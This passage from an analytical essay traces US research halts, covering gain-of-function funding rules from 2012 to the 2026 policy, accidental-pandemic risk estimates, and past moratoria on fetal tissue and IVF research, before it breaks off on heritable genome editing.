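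The American rules followed in February. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH, set seven criteria for funding any project likely to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. Officials above the NIH had to confirm that a project met all of them. For example, the research had to address a question of high significance to public health, and there had to be no safer way to answer it.

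Epstein thinks the most important criterion was that the virus could arise naturally. He calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never arise outside a laboratory, research on it protects nobody, and the laboratory becomes the only likely source of an outbreak.

An obvious weakness of the rules was that they covered only one strain. Within weeks, Chinese health authorities reported deaths from another bird flu, H7N9, and HHS had to extend the rules to it that August.

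### The 2014 funding pause

In 2014 the leading American government laboratories reported a series of accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved making a pathogen more dangerous, but they undermined the assurance that the best laboratories could handle dangerous pathogens safely.

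Scientists organised on both sides. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely. They added that its results were often unexpected, which made risks and benefits hard to assess accurately.

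On 17 October the White House paused federal funding for research that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy, and agencies could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Scientific American reported that Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist in New York, called the plan "a knee-jerk reaction".

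This boundary was wider than the one in 2012 and covered work that few people had worried about. The New York Times reported in 2017 that the pause initially affected 21 projects and that the NIH later let ten resume. Five of the ten concerned MERS. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so researchers who wanted to test treatments in them had to adapt the virus to mice, and that counted as making it more harmful in a mammal.

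### How researchers estimated the risk

The usual way to estimate the risk of an accidental pandemic is to multiply the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads around the world. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who directed a centre for health security, did this for a transmissible and deadly flu virus in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014).

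They started with the record of American laboratories that handled closely regulated pathogens at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. These laboratories had reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or a 0.2% chance of an infection for each year that one laboratory operated. In models of flu outbreaks, one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of setting off a pandemic. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

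Lipsitch and Inglesby then estimated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The lower figure comes from a 0.01% chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people, and the higher from a 0.1% chance of one that kills 1.4 billion. These are averages, and almost every laboratory-year would pass without any deaths.

The risk grows with the number of laboratories. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) estimates that if ten laboratories worked for ten years, there would be a nearly 20% chance of at least one worker becoming infected. With the same 5% to 60% range for onward spread, the programme would have a roughly 1% to 10% chance of causing a pandemic.

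Fouchier replied in the journal *mBio* in 2015 that general records from American laboratories did not apply to the one in Rotterdam, where vaccinated staff used sealed cabinets and several other safeguards. Taking these into account, he estimated that the work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. At that rate, even a virus capable of killing 1.4 billion people would cause an expected 0.04 deaths a year.

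The two results differ by a factor of at least three million. The table reworks the calculation to show which input accounts for the difference. The third row shows how rare infections would have to be to produce Fouchier's result if the chance of spread were 5%. The fourth adds an invented one-in-10,000 annual chance of a mistake that defeats all the safeguards at once.

| Assumptions | Chance of an infection per year | Chance that it spreads worldwide | Chance of a pandemic per year |
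|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low end | 1 in 500 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high end | 1 in 500 | 60% | About 1 in 830 |
| Infection rate that would match Fouchier's result | 1 in 1.65 billion | 5% | 1 in 33 billion |
| The same, with a rare mistake that defeats every safeguard | About 1 in 10,000 | 5% | About 1 in 200,000 |

Moving from one end of the range for spread to the other changes the answer only twelvefold, so nearly all of the gap comes from how effective the safeguards are assumed to be. Multiplying small chances of failure is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, and the same condition applied to the physical and biological barriers that the Asilomar organisers combined. Some mistakes defeat several safeguards at once. In 2014, for example, government staff contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1, and anyone who took the culture for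 the mild strain would have had no reason to use the stricter precautions. One rare mistake of this kind makes a pandemic about 165,000 times more likely in the fourth row than in the third.

This is a good reason to doubt Fouchier's figure, but Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate may also be wrong. They relied on four infections, so chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about a quarter of their estimate to two and a half times it. None of the four involved a pandemic flu strain, and a well-run flu laboratory may be much safer than average. But a national policy has to cover average and careless laboratories as well as the best ones.

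Both calculations also leave out deliberate misuse, which no accident record can measure.

### What the Gryphon assessment could measure

The 2014 pause came with a formal review, for which the NIH paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon's report, delivered in April 2016, ran to more than a thousand pages. It did not settle the argument between Fouchier and his critics, because its analysts concluded that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict how often accidents would infect someone.

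Instead, they modelled outbreaks to estimate how much worse an escape would be if a virus had a particular new property than if it were the natural strain. On this measure, only some of the experiments would add much to the risk of a pandemic. The comparison was useful for deciding which experiments needed the closest review, but it could not establish whether their risk was acceptable, because that also depends on the original risk. A tenfold increase matters far more if the original risk is one in a thousand than if it is one in a billion.

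Gryphon described the benefits in words and gave no overall figure for them either. Critics thought defenders of the research had exaggerated the benefits. Lipsitch argued in Scientific American that a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genome in ways scientists barely understood, and that their methods had never identified a dangerous strain before it caused a pandemic. If so, a list of mutations to watch for would give little warning.

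*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from 2016, explains that Lipsitch and his co-authors counted only the benefit a risky experiment offers beyond safer methods. They took this test from codes written to protect research subjects. Suppose a risky experiment would provide ten useful facts about a virus, and a study of its separate proteins would provide eight of them. Only the other two count in favour of taking the risk. Defenders of the experiment can reply that nobody knows in advance which facts will matter, but that argument would justify almost any dangerous experiment.

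### Defining the work by its result

The advisory board also reported in 2016, and recommended that the government stop listing viruses and instead consider what an experiment was likely to produce. The White House adopted this approach in January 2017. Under its guidance, a project needed special review if researchers could reasonably anticipate that it would create a pathogen likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death in many of them. This rule applied whatever organism the researchers started with.

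Some scientists objected that nobody can know what an experiment will produce before doing it, because if they could, there would be no reason to do it. Epstein answers that waiting for the result makes the review too late. Researchers already predict their results when they apply for grants, and a reviewer doesn't need to be certain to ask whether a dangerous result is likely.

HHS ended the pause for its own agencies in December 2017, when it adopted a review process based on this guidance. Over the next seven years it reviewed only four projects, which surprised people who had helped write the policy. It approved two with changes, funded the less risky parts of a third, and rejected the fourth.

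It is also hard to reconcile with a survey of biosafety staff by Gillum and colleagues, which Epstein cites. Of the 361 people who answered the question, 63 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same places, but either dozens of institutions were doing this research with almost no federal review, or many biosafety staff misunderstood the definition. The policy also exempted work on surveillance and vaccines, even if it produced a pathogen that met both conditions.

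The same confusion arose in the Senate in July 2021, when Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, then director of the NIH's infectious disease institute, shouted at each other about coronavirus research in Wuhan. Paul insisted that the NIH had funded gain-of-function research there, and Fauci denied it. Epstein points out that they were using different definitions. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, which the Wuhan research had done. Fauci meant work that required the special review, and the NIH had decided that the Wuhan research didn't require it.

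### The 2024 policy

The Biden administration published a stricter policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. COVID-19 had killed millions of people even though most of those infected survived, so the new definition covered pathogens likely to cause "moderate to severe" disease. The policy also removed the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccines. Lipsitch gave it an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but was disappointed that the public would not receive detailed information about risky projects. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) had already argued for publishing the government's reviews in advance.

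Epstein found the policy clearer in most respects but was puzzled that it dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle. Reviewers still had to decide that a project's benefits justified its risks. But without the principle, a researcher could argue that creating an entirely new pandemic virus would yield basic knowledge of incalculable value, which a reviewer could accept as justifying any risk.

Epstein also identified two gaps in the wording. The policy applied to changes made to a pathogen, so it did not cover making a harmless microbe dangerous. It also did not cover designing a new pathogen from scratch, which AI tools might eventually make possible. Like every earlier federal policy, it applied only to government-funded research.

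### The 2025 suspensions

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had written a replacement policy. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts warned that its vague wording could stop low-risk studies with large benefits.

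In June the NIH (2025) announced that it would end support for such research in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest. Grant holders had until 30 June to check their projects for any such research the agency had missed, according to a University of Maine notice.

By late July the NIH had suspended more than 40 grants. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. A year later, *Science* reported that 40 projects had been suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, in an article that Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The suspended work also included antibody studies that did not directly use any pathogen.

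Tuberculosis is an unlikely cause of a sudden pandemic, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics. But the order's definition included making an organism resistant to treatment, and the NIH cited that category for twelve of the suspended tuberculosis grants. Most of the suspended studies looked for genes that help the bacterium survive drugs or the immune system. According to Treatment Action Group, some were intended to weaken it. In a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology complained that the NIH had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had performed safely for more than 40 years (ASM 2025).

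The dispute was partly about who should interpret the definition. Staff at the NIH's infectious disease institute drew up a list of projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged safe. Matthew Memoli, the NIH's principal deputy director, told them to submit the full list. The NIH said in a statement, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that its staff had judged the projects "inappropriately" because the final decision had to wait for the new policy.

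That is a defensible reading of an order to suspend anything that might be dangerous. It would have done little harm if the government had issued the policy on schedule in 2025, but it did not do so until July 2026.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has a two-part definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. In the first part, the research must aim at, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

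1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror life;
2. disrupting immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
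7. creating or rebuilding an extinct or eradicated agent.

Under the second part, the research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system, and trade losses in an important farm product. Without this requirement, the seven outcomes would cover much ordinary microbiology. A student who breeds drug-resistant bacteria to study resistance has achieved the third outcome, but if the strain is harmless and easy to kill, the work should not meet the second requirement.

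Research that meets both parts can no longer receive federal money. A separate category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the outcomes and could have serious consequences. An agency can fund such work only after an independent body has reviewed it and confirmed that it does not meet the full definition. The researcher and a committee at their institution must first prepare a risk assessment and a plan to prevent the dangerous outcome.

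The review body serves the whole government, which makes it more independent than the 2017 system, under which HHS reviewed projects that its own agencies wanted to fund. Its members must include specialists in microbiology, biosafety, medicine, ethics and law enforcement, and agencies must publish the members' names. It should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in an emergency or a matter of national security.

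An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Researchers can face the same penalties for failing to recognise and report work that unexpectedly becomes dangerous. If they think a project may have become dangerous, they must stop work at once and report it within 24 hours. Funding agreements must also make compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover damages from anyone who obtains its money by making false statements.

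Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concerns. A scientist may therefore use federal money to design a new pathogen with software, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the pathogen. Covering such plans appears to close one of Epstein's two gaps. A White House group will monitor work that combines AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*.

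The exemption protects much harmless modelling, and a design on a computer cannot escape a laboratory and infect anyone. But the exemption treats the physical organism as the main danger. In 2011 the advisory board worried mainly about the information in two papers, and a computer file containing a dangerous design could raise the same worry.

The table compares the boundaries since 2012.

| Measure | Organisms covered | What brings a project within it | Effect |
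|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 moratorium | H5N1 flu | Could make the virus spread more easily between mammals | Researchers stop voluntarily |
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Likely to make the virus more harmful or transmissible in mammals | No federal money, with exemptions |
| 2017 policy | Any pathogen | Likely to create one that is both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Special review |
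| 2024 policy | Any pathogen | Similar, but moderate disease is enough | Special review |
| 2026 policy | Any agent that harms people, animals, plants or the environment | Any of seven outcomes, with serious consequences possible | No federal money, and review of "potential" cases |

### Supporters and critics

In an article quoted by Nextgov, the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, defended the policy by arguing that some research is too risky to pursue, that risks should be monitored across all of biomedicine, and that researchers and funders should answer for their judgements. According to Huxiu, he also wrote that funding agencies would no longer grade their own work. The record of the 2017 policy supports him on that point, since it led to reviews of four projects in seven years and probably missed some that needed review.

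Microbiologists have mostly been critical. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology welcomed the effort to hold other countries to American safety standards. But he thought the government should pay for better facilities and training, and should not risk banning research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

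Lipsitch has argued for tighter controls since the ferret experiments, so his doubts are harder to dismiss as a defence of his own field. He told *Science* that agencies might apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

The policy's wording supports his point. Research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome can be banned, while research with the "potential" for one can go to review. The policy defines "potential" as "a non-trivial likelihood" in the judgment of experts, but it does not define "substantial risk". Suppose experts think an experiment has a 5% chance of making an animal virus more transmissible. That chance is non-trivial, but agencies could disagree about whether it is substantial. One could refuse to consider the project,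 while another could send it to the review body and fund it.

It is also unclear how much the benefits count. Under the opening section, research should not happen "in any circumstance" unless its benefits outweigh its risks. A footnote to the definition adds that reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to drugs and vaccines against its possible harm. A lenient agency could use the footnote to decide that a risky vaccine project is not dangerous gain-of-function research, while a strict agency could give the footnote almost no weight.

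One passage is worded more broadly than its drafters can have intended. Researchers whose federally funded work has not been through the review body should halt it if it "has the potential to meet the definition of potential" dangerous research. Read literally, that covers work that only might be potentially dangerous, which includes a great deal of research on living pathogens.

### How a vague boundary fails in both directions

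Wording like this gives researchers good reason to be cautious. A researcher who reports a harmless project loses some months to a review, but could lose five years of funding for failing to report a dangerous one. Most will report too much, and some will choose a different subject, though nobody will be able to count the experiments they never propose. Segal raised this concern about deterrence when he told *Science* that the policy should not make the possible penalties for doing research seem more important than its benefits to public health.

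Vague definitions also let dangerous work through, because researchers still make the first decision. Everyone who applies for federal money for life-science research must state in writing whether the project meets the definitions. A researcher who sincerely believes that a virus will not become more transmissible can answer no, and the project then reaches the review body only if the institution or the funding agency disagrees or an auditor happens to pick it. The body may check up to a quarter of these negative answers each year, more than any earlier policy provided for, but an auditor who disagrees with a researcher must rely on the same undefined terms.

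Clearer wording would not close the most obvious gap, which is privately funded research. An institution that receives federal life-science funds must report its privately funded dangerous research every year, but the policy only encourages it to stop that work. A company with no federal funding does not have to report such research. The government acknowledges in a footnote that it would need a new law to stop the research everywhere. In an essay summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, supporters of the 2024 policy had already asked Congress for rules covering all research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, whoever funds it.

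A broad definition does much less damage when it leads to a quick review than when it leads to a halt. If 200 projects might be dangerous and only five are, reviewing all 200 for a month is a nuisance, but suspending them for a year is a serious loss. The 2012 moratorium could stop work immediately because its definition was narrow. The 2017 policy was less specific, but it only required a review. In 2025 the NIH combined the broadest definition so far with immediate suspension, and there was no review body to clear projects listed by mistake.

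The 2026 policy should eventually correct this by sending doubtful cases to review. However, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that the suspended projects would remain paused until the agency had set its own requirements for carrying out the policy. The review body was due in October 2026. One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, which puts the deadline in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. The guidance was still pending in September, and it is unclear whether any agency has published it since. Until the NIH does, a tuberculosis researcher who lost funding in July 2025 cannot ask the new body whether the work was dangerous.

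## Deciding how a halt ends: fetal tissue and IVF research in the United States

Like the tuberculosis researchers whose grants the NIH suspended in 2025, American scientists studying fetuses, fetal tissue or embryos have had to wait for an official body to act. Since 1974 the federal government has repeatedly halted their research until a committee could consider the ethics. The first halt ended within about a year because the committee reported. Later ones lasted much longer, because nobody appointed the committee or because the government rejected its advice.

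### The 1974 halt on fetal research

After the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in 1973, many Americans feared that scientists would experiment on fetuses before or after abortions. The House of Representatives voted 354 to 9 for a permanent bar on federal support for research on a fetus outside the womb with a beating heart. The Senate preferred a temporary halt, which Congress adopted in the National Research Act. The Act, signed by President Nixon on 12 July 1974, stopped the health department from supporting research on a living fetus before or after an induced abortion, except to help the fetus survive. The halt would last until a new national commission made recommendations.

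The commission's eleven members took office in December and had until 30 April 1975 to report. According to the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Research on the Fetus* (1975), they held seven meetings on the subject, heard 23 witnesses at a public hearing, and commissioned studies of what fetal research had achieved. They delivered their recommendations on 21 May, three weeks after the deadline.

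The members agreed that research not intended to help the fetus should pose only minimal risk, and that a planned abortion did not change the fetus's claim to protection. They disagreed about how to apply these principles. For example, a drug might not injure a fetus that doctors abort within two weeks, but might injure one that keeps developing for two months. Some members would have counted the risk to the first fetus as minimal. Others wanted to forbid anything that researchers would not do to a fetus going to term. The commission recommended that a national review body decide such cases.

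The commission also voted 9 to 1 to recommend lifting the halt immediately, partly because researchers had interpreted it so broadly that they had stopped acceptable work. By law, Congress's halt ended when the recommendations arrived on 21 May, regardless of their content. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had imposed its own moratorium in August 1974. Its *Protection of Human Subjects* (1975) lifted that moratorium on 8 August 1975 and replaced it with new rules.

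The halt would have continued if the commission had never reported, because the April deadline applied only to the commission. It ended promptly because the commission had members and staff, and because Congress wanted an answer.

### How IVF research lost its review board

The national review body in the 1975 rules became known as the Ethics Advisory Board. The department could not fund any project involving human IVF until the board had reviewed it and given advice. The commission had made no recommendation about IVF, and the department took the review requirement from its own earlier proposal, which most commenters had supported.

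In 1977 the department received an application from Vanderbilt University for IVF research. It passed scientific review, and in May 1978 the newly convened board agreed to consider it. After Louise Brown's birth that summer, the health secretary asked the board to examine IVF in general. The board held eleven public hearings and received more than 2,000 letters and other submissions.

The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) found the research ethically acceptable, by which the board meant "ethically defensible but still legitimately controverted". Its conditions included a 14-day limit on embryo culture, five years before the Warnock committee proposed one in Britain. The board left the decision about funding to the department and recommended sending the Vanderbilt application back to the NIH.

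The board's charter expired in 1980. Congress had recently created a separate commission to advise the president on bioethics, and people confused the two bodies' roles. As the Office of Technology Assessment (1993), in *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy*, explains, Congress persuaded the department to spend the board's money on the new commission. But the commission wrote reports on broad topics, such as the definition of death, and did not review grant applications. From then on, the halt on IVF research needed nobody to enforce it:

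1. The 1975 rule still barred funding for any IVF project that the board had not reviewed.
2. There was no board, so no project could get the review it needed, however good the science.
3. The health secretary could appoint a new board, but had no deadline for doing so.
4. Researchers knew this and stopped applying. The NIH estimated that they held back more than 100 applications between 1980 and 1987.
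5. With so few applications, there were few refusals for anyone to challenge.

The only federal body to examine the ethics of IVF research had found it acceptable, but the body's disappearance stopped the funding as effectively as a finding against the research would have. In 1988 the department published a draft charter for a new board. Most commenters supported it, but nobody signed it before President Reagan left office, and his successor, George H. W. Bush, did not revive the board.

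Meanwhile, private clinics offered IVF to patients. The board had expected this, and had argued that federal involvement could encourage well-designed studies of the risks to mothers and children. The halt therefore prevented federally funded safety research but did not stop clinics from using IVF.

Congress removed the requirement in June 1993 with one sentence in a long law about the NIH. The halt, which had begun without a public decision, ended with hardly any public debate. When a writer who opposed embryo research tried to trace the change the next year, congressional aides could not remember it, according to EWTN's *The Case of the Missing Moratorium*.

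Researchers soon began to apply for funding again, but BioWorld reported that the NIH was reluctant to fund them without specific guidelines. The NIH was still working out its policy when Congress moved to bar funding for research that destroys embryos. That ban has applied since 1996.

### When Congress replaced a date with a committee

Congress did once set an expiry date for a halt, when it suspended waivers of the minimal-risk limit on fetal research for three years in 1985. Under the 1975 rules, the Ethics Advisory Board could grant these waivers for individual projects. The suspension made little practical difference at first because there was no board to grant them.

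The same law created a board of twelve members of Congress, divided equally by party and chamber, to appoint a new ethics committee. The committee had to study fetal research as one of its first subjects. Congressional leaders took nearly a year to choose the board, and the board took about two and a half more years to appoint the committee. The committee first met in September 1988, less than a week before it was due to expire.

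Congress extended the committee for another year and the suspension of waivers until the committee reported, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Fetal Research and Applications* (1994). Then the senators on the board split over abortion and could not agree on a chair. The committee expired in September 1989 without issuing a report. Because Congress had tied the suspension to the committee instead of a date, the dispute over a chair prolonged the suspension.

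### The 1988 moratorium on fetal tissue transplants

In the 1980s, doctors hoped to treat Parkinson's disease by transplanting brain cells from aborted fetuses. Fetal brain cells grow readily after a transplant, while adult ones regenerate slowly if at all. On 22 March 1988, Robert Windom, the assistant secretary for health, imposed what his department called a temporary moratorium on federal funding for transplant research with tissue from induced abortions. The moratorium was meant to give an advisory panel time to examine the ethics.

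Within the year, the panel concluded that funding the research was acceptable public policy if the government adopted twelve guidelines to prevent abuses. The vote was 18 to 3, according to Fletcher's *Abortion Politics, Science, and Research Ethics*, and the NIH director's advisory committee endorsed the report unanimously. In November 1989, Health Secretary Louis Sullivan sided with the minority and extended the moratorium indefinitely.

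The minority feared that the research would encourage abortion. David Louisell, a law professor and the only member who had voted against lifting the 1974 halt, had similarly argued in 1975 that fetal experiments would give researchers an interest in particular abortions going ahead, and society an interest in permissive abortion generally. This is partly a claim about what people would do, so evidence could bear on it. But no panel could prove that the prospect of helping a patient would never influence a woman's decision, and Sullivan did not say what lesser standard of proof would have been enough.

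The panel was only advisory, so Sullivan was entitled to reject its advice. But the moratorium's terms did not set out what would happen after a favourable report, so scientists who had waited for the panel found that its report changed nothing. President Clinton lifted the moratorium on 22 January 1993, two days after taking office. It had lasted almost five years, and it ended because the president changed, not because of a new finding about abortion or transplants.

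### Fetal tissue policy from 2019 to 2026

Scientists also use fetal tissue to study infections and early development, and to give mice parts of a human immune system. In June 2019 the first Trump administration stopped the NIH's own laboratories from using tissue from induced abortions. CBHD's *Regulation of Human Fetal Tissue Research in the United States* explains that outside scientists could finish projects that already had funding, but new proposals needed an extra ethical review. The review board met in 2020 and rejected almost every proposal.

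Scientific American's *NIH ends fetal tissue research* describes that board as full of abortion opponents. The Charlotte Lozier Institute's *Federal Bioethics Commissions and Bias Against the Unborn* makes the opposite complaint about earlier federal panels. Both complaints reflect the power of whoever appoints the members. In April 2021 the Biden administration announced that it would no longer convene the board, and researchers went back to the ordinary grant process.

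On 22 January 2026 the NIH stopped all funding for research with tissue from elective abortions (NIH, 2026). Its main reasons were that alternatives such as organoids (small clusters of cells that imitate an organ), tissue chips and computer models had improved, and that research with fetal tissue had declined steadily since 2019, to 77 projects in fiscal year 2024. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, added that public money should go where it would do the most for innovation.

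Jerome Zack, a microbiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Scientific American that the number of projects had fallen because of the earlier restrictions. The timing supports his explanation, since the decline began in the year the first Trump administration restricted the research. But alternatives also improved during those years, and we can't separate the two causes by counting projects. A better test would be whether scientists in countries without such restrictions also gave up fetal tissue. If they did, improved alternatives would be the more likely explanation.

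A halt can produce evidence that seems to justify it. In the 1980s, an official who looked only at the number of IVF applications might have concluded that few scientists wanted to do the work.

Scientists also dispute the claim about alternatives. The ISSCR, the stem-cell society, agrees that alternatives deserve investment but says some questions still require fetal tissue. It also objected that the NIH had not consulted scientists or notified those with projects under way. Lawrence Goldstein, a cell biologist at the University of California, San Diego, pointed out that researchers need real tissue for comparison when studying diseases that begin before birth.

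The scientific reasons also don't explain the policy's scope. The NIH still allows research with tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths, though Scientific American reports that this tissue is much less useful. If fetal tissue were out of date, its source would not matter. The exemption makes more sense as a response to moral objections to abortion, which officials have also raised. HHS quoted Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as saying that "the ethics demand it". Bhattacharya called the use of aborted tissue "morally abhorrent", according to *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research* (Ertelt, 2026), an article on an anti-abortion news site.

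The reason for the bar affects how it could end. Laboratories can test organoids against fetal tissue, and if the organoids perform worse, that would be a reason to restore funding for some uses. It would not answer someone who thinks using fetal tissue is wrong. The NIH's announcement did not include an expiry date or a review.

On 20 October 2026, the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, adopted a similar bar that expires after two years. Officials will have to reconsider the policy by then, but the bar expires before President Trump's term ends, so the administration that imposed it will decide whether to renew it.

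### What to settle before a halt begins

The table compares the terms of these halts.

| Halt | Question to answer | Who was to answer it | Date set in advance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal research, 1974 | Should the government support it, and on what conditions? | National commission | Deadline for the report only | Commission reported, which ended Congress's halt |
| IVF research, 1980 | Is each project ethically acceptable? | Ethics Advisory Board, which had lapsed | None | Congress removed the requirement in 1993 |
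| Waivers for riskier fetal research, 1985 | When, if ever, is the extra risk acceptable? | Congressional ethics committee | Three years, then extended until the committee reported | Committee expired without reporting |
| Fetal tissue transplants, 1988 | Is the research acceptable? | Advisory panel | None | Secretary rejected the answer, and a new president lifted the halt |
| New fetal tissue grants, 2019 | Should the NIH fund this project? | Ethics board | None | Next administration stopped convening the board |
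| Fetal tissue, 2026 | None | Nobody | None | Still in force |

Whoever declares a halt should specify the question and which answers would end the halt. Windom gave the 1988 panel questions to consider, but Sullivan was free to require more certainty than the panel could offer. If a minister wants the final decision, the terms can at least require the minister to publish a reply to the committee by a fixed date and explain what evidence would change the decision.

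The committee that answers the question needs members and money from the start. Otherwise its opponents can block it without arguing about the research. One safeguard is to name a substitute, such as a national academy, that takes over if nobody has appointed the committee within, say, three months.

The halt needs its own expiry date even if the report has a deadline, because a committee can miss the deadline. Congress should be wary of giving up that expiry date in exchange for a promise of a report. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research had no expiry date, and it lasted more than three years while officials wrote a new policy.

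### What should happen if nobody reports

The remaining choice is what happens by default if the date arrives without an answer. The halt can continue, lapse, or pass to somebody who must decide.

A halt that continues by default keeps dangerous work stopped even if a committee is slow. This is a strong advantage if the harm could be severe and irreversible, as with a virus that might cause a pandemic. It also suits people who think researchers should have to show that their work is acceptable before they do it. But anyone who is content with the halt can prolong it by delaying appointments to the committee or withholding its money. Suppose, with invented figures, that the committee has a 20% chance of reporting each year. The halt will then last five years on average, with an 11% chance of lasting more than ten. If the people who control the appointments prefer the halt, the yearly chance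 of a report may be much lower than 20%.

A halt that lapses by default gives its supporters a reason to get the committee working, and it can't stay in force just because people forget about it. Researchers and patients also know the longest they may have to wait. But supporters of the research can obstruct the committee and wait for the halt to expire, so the work may resume without anyone having learned anything. This default is best when regulators could stop the work again before it did lasting harm, or when delay would harm patients.

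The decision could instead pass to a legislature or a minister, who would have to choose publicly by a fixed date. Voters would then know whom to hold responsible. That was hard to tell in the 1980s, when the IVF halt persisted because successive officials did nothing. But politicians can also miss deadlines, so this option still needs one of the others as a backup.

If a halt lapses into interim rules rather than unrestricted research, both sides have less to gain from obstruction. In 1975, for example, the national commission advised that existing review panels should apply its recommendations to each proposal until the department wrote new rules. Interim rules were already available for IVF in 1980, because the Ethics Advisory Board had published its conditions in 1979. If the 1975 rule had allowed the NIH to apply those conditions whenever there was no board, the board's disappearance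 would not have stopped the funding.

### When opponents never wanted a temporary halt

All of this advice assumes that the question is open, but many opponents of fetal research considered it settled. If a fetus has the same claims as any other human being, no committee's report can make it acceptable to experiment on one for the benefit of others. Louisell proposed that researchers do nothing to a fetus awaiting abortion that they would not do to one going to term. Some people replied that the fetus awaiting abortion would die anyway. Louisell answered that "all of us 'will die anyway'", and that we do not experiment on dying adults without their consent.

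Research on tissue from a dead fetus raises a different issue, because it cannot injure the fetus. The commission approved such research with no votes against. Opponents object to benefiting from an abortion they consider a killing, and to giving others a reason to approve of abortion. That objection does not weaken with time either. If a halt had an expiry date, opponents would have to win the same argument every few years, even though nothing relevant had changed.

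Opponents of the research also had reason to distrust the committees. A government that appoints a panel of researchers, doctors and ethicists can often guess the panel's conclusion, and people who think the research is a grave wrong have no duty to accept a majority vote on it. In their view, Sullivan broke no promise in 1989 when he refused to let a panel overrule a moral principle. The Washington Stand's *NIH Discontinues Fetal Tissue Research Funding* (2026) presents the latest bar as something advocates had sought for more than two decades.

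This argument is a coherent case for a permanent funding bar, but it doesn't justify calling the bar a moratorium. Scientists who are told that a halt is temporary may keep a laboratory together, or spend a year giving evidence to a panel whose findings cannot change the policy. If officials call the bar permanent, its critics know that they have to change the law or the government to end it.

Opponents of the research would also gain from this candour if they could persuade Congress to pass the bar, because the next health secretary can lift a bar that the current one imposes. Republican administrations restricted fetal tissue research in 1988, 2019 and 2026, and Democratic ones removed restrictions in 1993 and 2021. Congress, however, has kept its own bar on funding the destruction of embryos since 1996, through every change of president.

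## Getting a halt observed everywhere: heritable genome editing and mirror life

An act of Congress can stay in force through several presidencies, but it doesn't bind a laboratory in Shenzhen. People who aren't legally bound by a halt will observe it only if they have other reasons to. They may need money or publications from people who support the halt, fear getting caught, see little to gain from the work, or agree that it is wrong or dangerous. In 2018 none of these reasons stopped a Chinese scientist from editing embryos that became children. The change was heritable, so the children can pass it on to their own.

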